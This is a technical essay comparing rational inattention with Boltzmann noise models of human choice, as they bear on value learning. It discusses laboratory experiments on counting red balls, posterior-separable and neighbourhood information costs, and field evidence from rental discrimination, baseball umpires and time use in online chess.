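Researchers in value learning have identified the duplicate problem without considering attention. *LESS is More* (2020) describes a robot predicting whether a person will go left or right around an obstacle. Under Boltzmann choice, adding similar paths on the right makes the robot less confident that the person will go left. The paper's proposed model, LESS, corrects for the similarity between paths. *RLHF and IIA* (2023) makes the same point about text, where offering "feline" alongside "dog" and "cat" shouldn't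 make people less likely to choose "dog". *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025) proposes a requirement that adding a copy of an existing answer not change the learned reward.

These remedies don't require rational inattention. *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (2026) recommends nested logit, a random utility model that puts similar options into groups. With equal rewards, the probability of choosing either of the two buses is 2^ζ/(2^ζ + 1), where ζ measures how independent the person's noise is between them. This probability is two thirds at ζ = 1, as in the Boltzmann model, and 59% at ζ = 0.5, and it approaches one half as ζ approaches zero. An even split between buses and train is therefore evidence against plain Boltzmann noise, but not necessarily for costly attention.

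### When a new option makes an old one more popular

In any random utility model, including nested logit, adding a new option can't make an existing one more likely to be chosen. A person picks an option when its reward plus noise is higher than every other option's, and adding an option can't make that more likely. Economists call this property regularity or monotonicity. Dean and Neligh point out that it also follows from signal detection theory, in which people get a signal whose quality they don't control.

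Matějka and McKay show that rational inattention can violate it. Suppose an investor can hold cash, worth 0.5, or buy a share that pays 1 if the company does well and 0 if it does badly. The chance that it does well is 20%, and λ is 0.5. As in the earlier example, the investor holds cash without looking into the company. Now add a bet against the company, which pays 1 if it does badly and −1 if it does well. The chance of buying the share becomes:

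| | Without the bet | With the bet |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rational inattention, company does well | 0% | 93.8% |
| Rational inattention, company does badly | 0% | 3.6% |
| Boltzmann choice (β = 2), company does well | 73.1% | 72.1% |
| Boltzmann choice (β = 2), company does badly | 26.9% | 9.0% |

The bet is attractive but dangerous, so the investor has a reason to research the company. An investor who learns that the company is probably sound may as well buy the share.

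Fosgerau and colleagues found the same effect under their more general costs. In their example, adding a fourth option raises the overall probability of choosing the third from 29% to 51% under Shannon cost, and from 29% to 57% under a cost matched to nested logit. The new option has its highest payoff in the state where the third has its lowest, so having both available makes it more worthwhile to learn about the state. No single random utility model could reproduce the frequencies in both menus, although one could reproduce those in either menu alone.

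This is the most useful test because it rules out many rival models at once, but it requires the researcher to choose the new option carefully. If all the options look alike beforehand, both with and without the new one, rational inattention predicts Boltzmann probabilities for both menus, so adding the new option makes the old ones less likely to be chosen, as usual.

### What higher stakes can show

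People often make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. Rational inattention and Boltzmann noise both predict this, so it is not evidence for one over the other. Rational inattention explains it by people paying more attention when the stakes are higher, while in the Boltzmann model the noise is fixed and matters less when the gap in value is larger. When two options look alike beforehand, both models give the Bradley–Terry formula, with 1/λ in place of β under rational inattention. At β = 2 or λ = 0.5, both predict 73% accuracy for a gap of 0.5, 88% for a gap of 1 and 98% for a gap of 2.

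Accuracy that rises with rewards counts against models in which people can't adjust how much they learn. If someone gets a signal of fixed quality, doubling every reward gives them no reason to act on it differently. The same is true if their capacity to process information is fixed and they already use all of it.

For the same reason, some experimental results count equally against Shannon cost and Boltzmann noise. Dean and Neligh report that their subjects typically responded to stakes less strongly than Shannon cost predicts. Boltzmann choice with a constant β also predicts a stronger response than they found. They also found that people could tell 60 red balls from 50 more easily than 51 from 50, even when the rewards were the same. Neither model allows for this, because both predict the same choices in any two states with the same rewards.

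When options don't look alike beforehand, changing the stakes can separate the models, because it also changes the default weights in the rational inattention model. In the safe-or-risky example with g = 0.4, doubling the rewards raised the rationally inattentive person's chance of picking the good risky option from 52% to 81%. A Boltzmann chooser's chance would rise from 73% to 88%.

### Boltzmann models that avoid some of these contrasts

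So far, the Boltzmann chooser's noise has applied to the true reward, as though the person knew that reward but sometimes chose wrongly. Researchers in inverse reinforcement learning often apply the noise to expected reward instead. For example, Cundy and Filan make the probability of an action proportional to exp(β Q), where Q is the total reward the person can expect after taking that action.

An employer of this kind who knows only that 40% of applicants are good expects a reward of 0.4 from hiring, and at β = 2 hires 45% of the time. If 60% are good, the employer hires 55% of the time. So this version of Boltzmann choice responds to the prior and to how bad a bad hire would be. But the employer is equally likely to hire a good applicant or a bad one, unless the model also specifies what the employer has learned about each applicant. The researcher has to supply that learning in this version,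 whereas rational inattention derives it from the rewards and λ.

| Prediction | Boltzmann, true reward | Boltzmann, expected reward | Nested logit, true reward | Rational inattention |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The prior affects choices in a given state | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| A known duplicate draws choices from other options | Yes | Yes | Less, depending on ζ | No |
| People sometimes pick an option they know is worse in every state | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
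| A new option can make an old one more popular | No | No, if information stays fixed | No | Yes |
| Accuracy rises with the stakes | Yes | Yes, if people have some information | Yes | Yes |

The third row is harder to test than it looks. Kristensen and Zhu find rational inattention attractive partly because, unlike most random utility models, it allows for options that people never choose. But if nobody picks an option in a few hundred trials, the true probability of choosing it could be zero or just very small.

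The fixed-weight formula is even more flexible. Ortega and Braun allow both q and β to change with the set of options. A researcher who re-estimates q for every prior and every set of options can therefore reproduce everything rational inattention predicts, including the investor who starts buying shares, but can't predict any of it in advance. In rational inattention, ties aside, the prior, the rewards and λ determine the default weights, so the researcher can't adjust them separately.

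## Laboratory tests of costly attention

In a laboratory, economists can set the reward for every option in every state and tell people the prior. They then record state-dependent choice data, which is how often people pick each option in each state. Because they know what every choice was worth, they can study mistakes without first inferring anyone's values. Their experiments support the general idea that people gather information as though weighing its benefits against a cost. However, that cost doesn't behave like Shannon cost.

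### Two conditions for optimal attention

Andrew Caplin, Daniel Martin and Mark Dean worked out the two conditions that costly attention predicts when the researcher knows nothing about the form of the cost.

Caplin and Martin introduced No Improving Action Switches, a formal version of the rule that people make the best use of whatever they have learned. Suppose there are two states and two options, with A better in state 1 and B better in state 2. Write G1 for the amount by which A beats B in state 1, G2 for the amount by which B beats A in state 2, and π for the prior probability of state 1. The condition is then

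π P(A|1) G1 ≥ (1 − π) P(A|2) G2, and

(1 − π) P(B|2) G2 ≥ π P(B|1) G1.

The first inequality fails if the person would do better by picking B every time they now pick A, and the second fails if they would gain from picking A every time they now pick B. When the states are equally likely and G1 equals G2, both inequalities reduce to P(A|1) ≥ P(A|2).

No Improving Attention Cycles concerns how people divide their attention among decisions. Suppose a person takes what they learn in one decision and swaps it with what they learn in another that has the same prior. The total cost of information stays the same, because the person still gathers the same information overall. If the swap would raise the total reward, the person was paying attention in the wrong places. For two decisions with equally likely states, Dean (2022), in *Rational Inattention Lecture 5*, gives the condition as

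ΔP(A|1) ΔG1 + ΔP(B|2) ΔG2 ≥ 0,

where Δ is the change from one decision to the other. Roughly, accuracy must not fall where it becomes more valuable.

*Revealed Preference, Rational Inattention, and Costly Information Acquisition* (Caplin and Dean, 2014) gives an example of behaviour that no information cost can explain, because the person looks more closely where less is at stake. In one decision, A pays 10 in state 1 and B pays 20 in state 2, and the person picks correctly two thirds of the time. In another, B pays only 10, and the person picks correctly three quarters of the time. The expected rewards are 10 and 7.5, for a total of 17.5. Swapping the two levels of accuracy would raise the total to about 17.9.

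Caplin and Dean prove that the two conditions are sufficient as well as necessary. If a finite data set satisfies both, some information cost makes the behaviour optimal. That cost could be Shannon cost, a fixed capacity, a fixed cost for learning the true state, or a form no one has proposed. The researcher never needs to observe what people learned, because the average belief behind a choice can be inferred from the states in which a person makes it.

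### An option that makes another more popular

Dean and Neligh tested these conditions, and Shannon cost in particular, with four experiments built on one task. A screen shows 100 balls, some red and some blue, and the reward for each option depends on how many are red. The subjects were students in New York. They knew the prior and had no time limit, so anyone willing to count could be right every time, and a few did count. They couldn't leave early by hurrying, because everyone had to stay until the last person finished. Each subject made each decision 50 or 75 times, with the balls in new positions each time. A 2018 draft gives figures for all four experiments, and the version published in 2023 draws the same conclusions.

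The first experiment tested whether a new option can make an old one more popular, as rational inattention allows and random utility models forbid. Half the screens had 49 red balls and half had 51. The 28 subjects earned points, each worth a 1% chance of winning $20. To begin with, they chose between a safe option and a small gamble:

| Option | Points with 49 red balls | Points with 51 red balls |
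| --- | --- | --- |
| Safe option | 50 | 50 |
| Small gamble | 30 or 40 | 52 or 55 |
| Large gamble (added later) | 100 | 0 |

With only the first two options, subjects who counted perfectly could gain at most five points over the safe option, so they had little reason to look closely. Adding the large gamble made an accurate count much more valuable. With it available, subjects picked the small gamble on 55.6% of the screens with 51 red balls, up from 28.3%. On screens with 49 red balls, where the small gamble was a bad choice, the rate rose only from 4.8% to 6.6%. The subjects had apparently started looking, and when they found 51 red balls they took the small gamble.

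Four groups of seven people faced slightly different payoffs. When a new option was added, people chose an existing one more often, clearly or nearly so in three groups and slightly in the fourth. Individually, 39% of subjects showed a statistically significant violation of the rule that adding an option can't make an existing one more likely to be chosen. Signal detection theory implies the same rule, so the result also counts against that theory.

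Boltzmann noise also fails to explain how rarely subjects chose the small gamble before the large one was available. With 51 red balls, the small gamble was already the best option, so someone who chooses noisily based on the true reward, as the Boltzmann model assumes, would have picked it more than half the time at any positive β. The subjects picked it 28% of the time.

### Larger prizes

In the second experiment, 52 subjects again saw either 49 or 51 red balls, but now they only had to say which. A right answer earned 5, 40, 70 or 95 points towards a $40 prize, and a wrong answer earned nothing. When both answers are equally likely and earn the same reward, the conditions of Caplin, Martin and Dean require people to pick each answer at least as often when it is right as when it is wrong, and to be no less accurate when the reward is higher.

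Both conditions, No Improving Attention Cycles and No Improving Action Switches, hold in the pooled data. In the 2018 draft, 81% of subjects show no statistically significant violation of either condition, 17% violate only No Improving Attention Cycles, and 2% violate only No Improving Action Switches. Some of the violations may come from tiredness. Subjects saw the prizes in randomly ordered blocks and were more accurate in their first block, so someone who started with the 5-point block could look as though bigger prizes made them worse. Excluding the first block raises the share with no significant violation to 88%.

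Shannon cost makes a much stronger prediction, that a person's accuracy at one prize determines their accuracy at every other prize. Boltzmann choice predicts the same in this task. The log odds of a right answer equal the prize divided by λ under Shannon cost, and β times the prize under Boltzmann choice, so accuracy at one prize is enough to calculate λ or β. If a person is right 70% of the time for 40 points, the log odds are 0.85. For 95 points they should be 95/40 times as large, or 2.01, which means an accuracy of about 88%.

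Caplin, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Testing Capacity-Constrained Learning*, reanalysed the data from the published version of this experiment. The table compares the accuracies implied by their figures with those each formula predicts from the 40-point result.

| Prize in points | Actual accuracy | Prediction from the 40-point result | λ that would fit this prize alone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
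| 5 | 66.8% | 52.8% | 7 |
| 40 | 71.2% | – | 44 |
| 70 | 72.1% | 82.9% | 74 |
| 95 | 75.3% | 89.5% | 85 |

People did surprisingly well when the prize was 5 points and surprisingly badly when it was 95. To fit the results for all four prizes, λ would have to grow about twelvefold, or β would have to shrink to a twelfth of its value.

Averages can exaggerate this problem. If half of a group always counted the balls and the other half always guessed, the group's accuracy would be 75% at every prize, whatever each person's λ. Some subjects did stay near 50% at both the lowest and the highest prize, while others were almost perfect for 5 points. But Dean and Neligh also compared pairs of prizes within each person. Accuracy rose significantly more slowly than Shannon cost predicts in 66 of the 221 comparisons, and significantly faster in only 8.

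For a constant λ to fit the pooled data, subjects would have to value the points so that a 95% chance of $40 was worth only about 1.6 times as much as a 5% chance. That is hard to believe, since the ratio would be 19 for a subject who maximises expected utility.

More plausibly, people like to be right. The experimenters paid for one question drawn at random from 200, so even the 95-point prize was worth only about 19 cents a question in expectation. Suppose a right answer also brings satisfaction worth a constant 146 points, or 29 cents a question. Either formula then predicts accuracies of 67%, 70%, 73% and 75%, close to the real ones. *Rational Inattention, Competitive Supply, and Psychometrics* (Caplin, Csaba and colleagues, 2018) provides some independent evidence for such a motive. It found that people spent a fair amount of time on a similar task even when right answers earned nothing.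 So the slow response rules out a constant λ or β applied to the prizes alone. It doesn't rule out a constant applied to everything the subjects cared about, but an outside observer would have to know about the extra 146 points.

### New priors

In the third experiment, 54 subjects distinguished 47 red balls (state 1) from 53 (state 2) for $10. The experimenters told them that the chance of state 1 was 50%, 60%, 75% or 85%. Option A was right in state 1 and option B in state 2. Boltzmann noise around the true reward predicts the same choices in each state whatever the prior. The subjects instead moved towards A as state 1 became more likely:

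| Prior chance of state 1 | Picked A in state 1 | Picked A in state 2 | Share of B choices that were right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 77% | 29% | 76% |
| 60% | 88% | 38% | 78% |
| 75% | 90% | 40% | 67% |
| 85% | 91% | 51% | 49% |

No Improving Action Switches requires the last column to be at least 50%, since otherwise people would do better to pick A. The first three rows are well above 50% and the fourth is about 50%. At the 85% prior, 11% of subjects violated the condition significantly, compared with 2% or fewer at the other priors. If people had ignored the prior and kept choosing as they did at the 50% prior, only 35% of their B choices at the 85% prior would have been right.

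Shannon cost also predicts that each person stops looking at a particular level of confidence, as in the earlier hiring example, and that a moderate change in the prior won't alter that level. Dean and Neligh estimated that level for each subject from the 50% prior. Someone who stopped at 70% confidence should pick A without looking once the prior for A reaches 75%.

This partly worked. At the 75% prior, 46% of the subjects who clearly should have stopped looking never picked B, compared with 10% of those who clearly should have continued. The figures were 33% and 3% at the 60% prior, and 41% and 14% at the 85% prior. So the theory identifies people who are more likely to stop looking, but more than half of those it identifies keep looking.

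Among those who should have continued, five of six comparisons showed no significant change in the level of confidence. The small samples weaken this support for the theory, since only 10 people clearly belonged in this group at the 75% prior and 8 at the 85% prior. However, the test is a little unfair to the theory, because if some screens are easier than others, a person who usually shouldn't bother to look may sensibly look at the easy ones.

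### States with equal rewards

In the fourth experiment, 23 subjects could earn $10 for saying correctly whether a screen had more than 50 red balls. The number of equally likely states ranged from 8 (47 to 54 red balls) to 20 (41 to 60). A right answer was worth the same in every state, so Shannon cost and Boltzmann choice both predict the same accuracy with 51 red balls as with 60.

Accuracy rose by about 3 percentage points for each ball the count was further from 50. This is unsurprising, since close counts are harder to judge.

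This failure is harder to explain away than the slow response to prizes. A liking for being right wouldn't explain it, because that adds the same amount to the reward in every state. A value learner that assumes either formula would infer from the extra mistakes near 50 that the subjects cared less about those answers.

### The scorecard

The table compares three theories across the four experiments. "Boltzmann" means noise around the true reward with a constant β, and "any cost" means optimal attention under an information cost of any form.

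| What changed | Boltzmann | Shannon cost | Any cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| An added option | Fails: predicts that the old options lose ground | Allows the observed increase | Broadly passes |
| Prizes from 5 to 95 points | Right direction, response much too strong | Right direction, response much too strong | Passes for 81% of subjects |
| Priors from 0.50 to 0.85 | Fails: predicts no change within a state | Partly passes | Passes for most subjects |
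| Distance from 50, with equal rewards | Fails: predicts no effect | Fails: predicts no effect | Allows the effect |

The Shannon cost model does better than the Boltzmann noise model when the options or priors change, but no better when only the similarity of the states or the prizes change.

### Other measures of cost

Each of Shannon cost's failures suggests a repair. To fix the response to prizes, economists can keep the structure of Shannon cost and replace entropy. A posterior-separable cost has the form

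κ × [expected T(posterior) − T(prior)],

where κ is a constant and T is any strictly convex function of the person's beliefs. T measures how definite those beliefs are, and Shannon cost is the case in which T is minus the entropy. A different T changes how quickly extra accuracy becomes more expensive as a person approaches certainty.

Dean and Neligh used a family of such functions with one extra parameter, ρ, where ρ = 1 gives Shannon cost. For the prize experiment, their best estimate was ρ = 13.4. At that value, the cost of accuracy rises so steeply that large prizes soon add little to it. They also tried raising Shannon cost to a power, which they estimated at 4.2, so that doubling the information multiplies its cost by about 19. They compared the models using the Bayesian information criterion, a score that penalises extra parameters and is lower for better models. Shannon cost scored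 379, the power version 55 and the ρ family 56. Both alternatives clearly improve on Shannon cost, but their scores in this experiment are too close to show which is better.

Neither of them explains why people confuse 50 with 51 more often than 41 with 60. Benjamin Hébert and Michael Woodford proposed grouping the states into overlapping neighbourhoods, such as {49, 50}, {50, 51} and {51, 52}. Each neighbourhood has its own cost for the information that distinguishes the states within it, and the total cost is the sum. Dean and Neligh also included one large neighbourhood that contains every state.

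This penalises abrupt changes in behaviour. Suppose two neighbouring states are equally likely, and a person picks "more than 50" 20% of the time in one and 80% in the other. Distinguishing the states that well takes 0.28 bits. If the probability instead climbs from 20% to 40%, 60% and 80% over four successive states, the three steps take a total of only 0.10 bits. It is therefore better to let accuracy fall gradually near the threshold, as the subjects did. For the fourth experiment, neighbourhood costs lowered the score from 485 to 326. Hébert and Woodford also showed that such costs can arise when a person gathers information a little at a time.

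Dean, Andrew Caplin and John Leahy proved in *Rationally Inattentive Behavior* (2022) that Shannon cost is the only posterior-separable cost with two properties. First, a moderate change in the prior does not change people's posteriors. Second, only payoffs matter, so people behave the same way in states with equal rewards. The ball experiments give some support to the first property and contradict the second. Neighbourhood costs have only the first.

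Dean's lecture also points to *The Cost of Information*, in which Luciano Pomatto, Philipp Strack and Omer Tamuz start from a different principle, constant marginal cost. Two independent looks at the same question should cost twice as much as one. Shannon cost gives a discount on the second look. If each look is right 75% of the time, one carries 0.19 bits and two carry 0.33, because part of what the second look provides is confirmation. Pomatto, Strack and Tamuz also require that a person who flips a coin to decide whether to look pays half the cost on average. With some technical conditions, these requirements lead to

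cost = Σ c(s, t) × D(s, t),

where the sum runs over all ordered pairs of different states. D(s, t) measures how strongly the signal tends to favour s over t when s is true: it is the average logarithm of the ratio between the signal's probability in s and its probability in t. The coefficient c(s, t) says how hard it is to tell s from t, so a researcher can make it large for 50 and 51 and small for 41 and 60.

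This accounts well for the effect of similarity, but only partly for the effect of prizes. If someone is right 71% of the time for 40 points, the formula predicts 85% for 95 points. That is closer to the actual 75% than the 90% predicted with Shannon cost, but still much too high.

Dean combines the neighbourhoods with the new entropy to explain both failures. When he fits the second and fourth experiments together, Shannon cost scores 1,689, neighbourhoods alone score 738, and the combination scores 421. The combined model has three parameters, while Shannon cost has one.

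### Measuring one person's costs

If information costs vary between people, a single formula for everyone may be the wrong goal. Caplin, Csaba and colleagues show how to recover a person's cost from their choices without assuming a formula, by treating the person like a competitive firm. A firm expands output until the last unit costs as much to make as it sells for. A person likewise improves their accuracy until the attention cost of a little more equals the extra reward. An experimenter can therefore measure the marginal cost of accuracy by varying the prize, then add up the marginal costs to get the total.

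With only a few prizes, the method gives bounds on the cost of attention. In the ball experiment, average accuracy rose from 71.2% with a prize of 40 points to 75.3% with a prize of 95. If we treat the group as one person, the extra 4.2 percentage points weren't worth having at 40 points, so they must cost at least 40 × 0.042, or 1.7 points. They were worth having at 95, so they cost at most 95 × 0.042, or 4.0 points.

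Caplin and colleagues tested the method by showing online workers 24 polygons and asking whether more had seven sides or nine. Estimated attention costs were closely related to the time people took, which suggests that the estimates capture real effort. Prizes had a weak effect here too. In the pooled data, accuracy was 63% for a prize of 1 point, 69% for 16 points and 68% for 32. The drop from 69% to 68% technically violates No Improving Attention Cycles, but it is well within sampling error.

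In *Estimating information cost functions in models of rational inattention*, Dewan and Neligh (2020) varied the prize much more finely. They asked 81 people how many dots were on a screen, from 38 to 42, once for every prize from 1 to 100 points. Of the 81, 70 (86%) behaved consistently with optimal attention under some cost, but only 42 of those 70 clearly did better for larger prizes.

For each of the 42, Dewan and Neligh looked for the cost that best explained how accuracy changed with the prize:

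| Best-fitting cost | How accuracy changes with the prize | People |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Shannon cost | Follows a logistic curve | 19 |
| Fixed fee for a closer look | Jumps at one prize | 10 |
| Tsallis entropy, a generalisation of Shannon entropy | Depends on an extra parameter | 7 |
| Paying for a more precise, normally distributed signal | Rises quickly, then levels off | 6 |

Suppose someone doing a counting task is right 30% of the time after a glance and 80% of the time after counting, and that counting is as unpleasant as losing 30 points, whatever the prize. Counting raises the chance of winning by 50 percentage points, so the person glances when the prize is below 60 points and counts when it is above 60. No single value of β describes this behavior well.

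Shannon cost looks better here than in the ball experiments, since it fit best of the nine models that Dewan and Neligh tried for 45% of the people who responded to prizes. Boltzmann choice would fit those people equally well, because with five equally likely answers it gives the same logistic curve. The comparison also leaves out the 28 people who were consistent with optimal attention but didn't clearly respond to prizes. Even the best-fitting of the nine models may not fit well.

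Dean and Neligh found similar variety. In their prize experiment, a generalised cost best described 42% of subjects and Shannon cost best described 29%. The remaining 29% behaved most like people who gathered no information.

### What the theory still rules out

Rational inattention can be refuted even when the theory allows any information cost. People who systematically misuse what they know would refute it, as would people whose accuracy reliably fell as the stakes rose, perhaps because they panicked under pressure. Dewan and Neligh rejected it for 11 of their 81 subjects.

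Still, the tests are lenient. In the ball experiment with varying prizes, a Boltzmann chooser would pass both conditions, as would someone whose accuracy never changed, so the 81% pass rate doesn't favour costly attention over Boltzmann noise. When only the prior changes, the No Improving Attention Cycles condition doesn't restrict behaviour, because the general theory doesn't specify how the cost of information depends on the prior. The experiments that added an option or changed the prior provide better evidence, since both produced behaviour that simple noise can't explain.

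Caplin and Dean prove that the general test gets no stricter if researchers add the sensible assumptions that better information costs more, that not looking is free, and that people can randomise between ways of learning. To get sharper predictions, researchers must assume a narrower family of costs.

The repaired models do this, and experiments can refute them because a cost function with three parameters still has to explain many choice frequencies at once. It is less clear whether parameters from one task carry over to another. Fitted separately, the extra entropy parameter ρ is 13.4 in the prize experiment and about 1 in the experiment on similar states; a joint fit gives 8.4. The fourth experiment had only one prize and so provides little evidence about how people respond to prizes, which may explain the gap. The scores above measure how well the models fit the same choices that researchers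 used to estimate them, so predicting behaviour in a new task would be a better test.

Researchers can sharply test a narrower theory in which people choose only from a fixed set of ways to learn. Fixed capacity is one example. Under this theory, people should already be using the best way available, however small the prize. Replacing what they learned in one decision with what they learned in another should therefore never raise their expected reward in the first. Caplin, Martin and colleagues call this condition No Improving (Action or Attention) Switches. In tasks where people match an answer to a state and only the prize changes, the condition requires accuracy to be the same at every prize.

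Caplin and colleagues applied the test to several data sets:

| Task | Accuracy at the lowest prizes | Accuracy at the highest prizes | Reject fixed capacity? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 49 or 51 red balls | 67% | 75% | Yes |
| Seven- or nine-sided polygons | 63% | 68% | Yes |
| Counting 38 to 42 dots | 48% | 71% | Yes |
| Three or four correct equations out of seven | 83% | 84% | No |
| Judging an angle | 45% | 44% | No |

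Pooling the subjects' data does no harm here, because if each person's accuracy stayed constant, the average would too. In the equations task, people were already so accurate at the lowest prize that they had little room to improve. The angles task is more informative because they had plenty of room. Dewan and Neligh's subjects had to say whether an angle was 35, 40, 45, 50 or 55 degrees, and they were wrong more than half the time at every prize level. Looking at an angle for longer apparently doesn't help much, whereas people can correct a mistake in counting dots by counting again.

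The results of the angles task are consistent with optimal attention, since people may have had no better way to learn at any effort they were willing to make. But the results are very hard to reconcile with a constant λ or β. Prizes averaged 13 points in the lowest quarter and 88 in the highest. A Boltzmann model that matches people's accuracy at the low prizes predicts that they will be right over 99% of the time at the high ones, but they were right 44% of the time.

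## Evidence from chess, markets and other field settings

Laboratory subjects usually face an unfamiliar task, whereas rational inattention should work best for people who have made the same kind of decision many times. Field studies can observe such people, including professional pitchers and chess players with thousands of games behind them. But outside the laboratory, researchers rarely know what each option was worth or how much effort it took to find out. As a result, field studies tend to run together three claims:

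- **Attention affects decisions.** People choose better when they look for longer or can look more easily.
- **Attention is responsive.** People look harder when more is at stake, or when what they learn is more likely to change their minds.
- **Attention is optimal.** People keep looking until the gain from looking a little longer no longer covers the cost.

Attention can respond to the stakes without being optimal. A driver who checks the mirrors twice as often on a motorway is responding to the danger, but may still check far too rarely. Matějka and McKay's choice formula assumes optimal attention, so evidence that people look harder when more is at stake doesn't establish the formula. That evidence also doesn't show that Boltzmann choice predicts people's decisions badly, because the Boltzmann formula doesn't predict where people look.

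### What landlords and employers read

In *Attention Discrimination*, Bartoš, Bauer and colleagues (2016) recorded what people read before making a decision. The figures here come from a 2014 version of the paper. The researchers answered 1,800 Czech rental advertisements by email, using a name typical of the white majority, a Roma name or a Vietnamese name. Some emails only expressed interest in the flat. Others also linked to the applicant's website, where five boxes hid the applicant's education, job, age, marital status and smoking habits. A visitor could open only one box at a time. Each link carried a hidden number, so the researchers knew which landlords had followed it and what they had read.

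| | Majority name | Minority name |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Invited to a viewing, email without a link | 78% | 41% |
| Invited to a viewing, email with a link | 72% | 49% |
| Landlord opened the website | 33% | 41% |
| Average number of boxes opened, all landlords | 1.29 | 1.75 |

Landlords invited minority applicants less often but read more about them. In the Czech and German labour markets, where the team sent job applications with a link to a CV, employers instead put more effort into opening and reading the CVs of majority applicants. They also read less about applicants who mentioned being unemployed.

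Bartoš and colleagues explain both results with one model. The decision maker has a belief about the average quality of each group and accepts an applicant whose expected quality is above a threshold. Information is useful only if it might change the decision, so it is most useful for groups whose average is close to the threshold. Suppose quality varies within each group with a standard deviation of 1. Learning an applicant's exact quality is then worth 0.31 on average if the group's average is 0.2 above the threshold, but only 0.08 if it is 1 above.

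Landlords accept most applicants, so a majority applicant seems safe to accept without checking, while the decision on a minority applicant is less clear. Employers reject most applicants, so an application from someone in a group they think poorly of seems not worth reading. Both patterns hurt minority applicants, because landlords' extra scrutiny mostly uncovers reasons to refuse them, and employers give them less of the scrutiny they need to have any chance of being accepted.

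The reversal is good evidence that attention is responsive, because a simple dislike of reading about minorities can't explain why landlords read more about them. But the study doesn't show that landlords read the right amount, because nobody measured what a better tenant was worth to them or how much effort a click took. It also doesn't compare a rational inattention model with a logit model. A researcher could fit the invitation rates of 78% and 41% with the Boltzmann formula by assuming that landlords get less reward from minority tenants. The clicks show that this would leave out differences in attention, but they don't show how much of the gap comes from taste, because "quality" in the model can include the landlord's prejudice.

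Archsmith, Heyes and colleagues (2021), in *The Dynamics of Inattention in the (Baseball) Field*, found that baseball umpires also put more effort into calls that matter more, and then make more errors on later ones. The increase in errors disappears after the break at the end of an inning. This looks more like a limited supply of attention that rest restores than like the constant penalty per bit of information that most recent models assume.

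Health insurance is closer to the choices that interest economists, since policies are long and mistakes are expensive. In *Endogenous Information Acquisition and Insurance Choice*, Brown and Jeon (2020) treat how much buyers find out as part of their decision. Howard (2023), in *A Check for Rational Inattention*, lists their paper among many field studies that generally find people allocate attention strategically. This supports the claim that attention is responsive, but testing whether it is optimal would also require knowing how much a better choice was worth to each buyer and how much effort finding it would have taken.

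### Thinking time in online chess

In fast online chess, each player gets a fixed amount of time for the whole game and loses if it runs out. Thinking longer about one move improves that move but leaves less time for later ones. *A Check for Rational Inattention* (Howard, 2024) measures both effects in the same unit, the probability of winning. The detailed figures below are from the 2023 manuscript, not this final version.

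The data come from games played on Lichess, a popular chess website, in April 2017. They include about 68 million moves evaluated by Stockfish, a chess engine much stronger than any human. Howard used about 25 million of these, from rated games outside tournaments. Each game had one of seven time limits, from 15 seconds to 15 minutes per player. On average, players spent half a second on a move in the shortest games and 14 seconds in the longest.

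Howard measured the marginal cost of thinking as the fall in a player's chance of winning when the player has one second less. To calculate it, he estimated how the chance of winning depends on the engine's evaluation of the position and the time left on both clocks, separately for each time limit and for five levels of skill.

The benefit of thinking longer is harder to measure, because players think longest about the hardest positions and then often play them badly. This makes extra thought look harmful in the raw data. In three-minute games, each extra second spent on a move was associated with a result 0.04 pawns worse by engine evaluation.

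Howard therefore used the time limit as an instrument, a source of variation in thinking time that should be unrelated to how hard the position is. The same players think about 1.7 seconds longer per move in five-minute games than in three-minute games, and this comparison implies that each extra second improves their moves by 0.03 pawns.

In the main test, Howard matched each move with one the same player made at the same turn of another game, from a position with a similar evaluation but under the next shorter or longer time limit. He valued both resulting positions as though the clocks showed the times in the original game, so that only the quality of the moves differed. He then divided the difference in the chance of winning by the difference in thinking time to get the marginal benefit of a second of thought.

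Each extra second helps less than the one before. A comparison with a shorter game therefore overestimates what one more second would have been worth, and a comparison with a longer game underestimates it. If even the overestimate is below the cost, players are thinking too long. The table shows this test, in percentage points of winning probability per second:

| Time limit | Benefit of another second (overestimate) | Cost of another second |
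| --- | --- | --- |
| 30 seconds | 2.78 | 4.27 |
| 1 minute | 1.07 | 1.66 |
| 3 minutes | 0.27 | 0.29 |
| 5 minutes | 0.06 | 0.11 |
| 10 minutes | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| 15 minutes | 0.07 | 0.01 |

In the 30-second and one-minute games, players clearly think too long. The five-minute result would be significant by itself, but not after a correction for the twelve comparisons Howard made. The three-minute difference could easily be chance. Players who move too fast would show up in the comparisons with longer games, but none of those was statistically significant.

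Howard roughly estimates that players think 40% too long. He takes the benefit of a second of thinking to be half the loss from using that second, and notes that the benefit falls about a hundredfold when thinking time rises tenfold. If so, the benefit halves when thinking time rises by about 40%. In the two fastest games in the table, the benefit is closer to two thirds of the loss, which would imply that players think about 25% too long. But the table overestimates the benefit, so the true figure could be higher.

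### Who thinks too long

The averages combine players who behaved very differently. In 30-second games, every skill group except the top fifth thought too long. In one-minute and five-minute games, the bottom two fifths did, and in three-minute games, only the bottom fifth did. For the weakest players in the fastest games, the loss from thinking for another second was three to six times the estimated benefit. Howard couldn't reject the hypothesis that the strongest players allocated their attention optimally under any time limit.

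Early in a game, players' thinking time was consistent with optimal attention, but they thought too long when their clocks ran low. The evidence that they did so is very strong in games of up to three minutes, borderline in five-minute games and absent in ten-minute games.

The weak players adjust their attention to the clock, but not optimally. They move faster in shorter games, and their last second of thought has a higher benefit there, as it should. But the harm from using up a second rises faster than the benefit, so they would need to speed up more than they do.

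Lichess's low-time warning provides further evidence. When a player in a one-minute game has ten seconds left, the site beeps and turns the clock red. Many players move just after the beep, then play their next moves faster, and their average mistake grows by about 0.37 pawns. Weaker players react more strongly. The clock is always on the screen, so a player who was already allocating time well would have no reason to react to the beep. Howard argues that the warning helps because time matters more than accuracy by that stage. But he infers this benefit from the earlier estimates instead of observing more wins, and he can't rule out that the beep makes some players rush too much.

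Strong players pass the test, but this shows only that they make no error large enough for it to detect. The test compares an overestimate of the benefit of thinking longer with the cost, so a player could think somewhat too long and still pass. In ten-minute games, strong players may even think too little. The underestimate of the benefit there is 0.054 percentage points per second and the cost is 0.030, but the difference is within sampling error.

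It is also unclear why strong players are better at this. In three-minute games, the top fifth of players make more than twice as many moves in a month as the bottom fifth, so practice may explain the difference as well as talent does. The sample includes only people who play chess online under more than one time limit, and only games that somebody later asked the engine to review. Howard expects the general population to do worse, which is plausible but untested.

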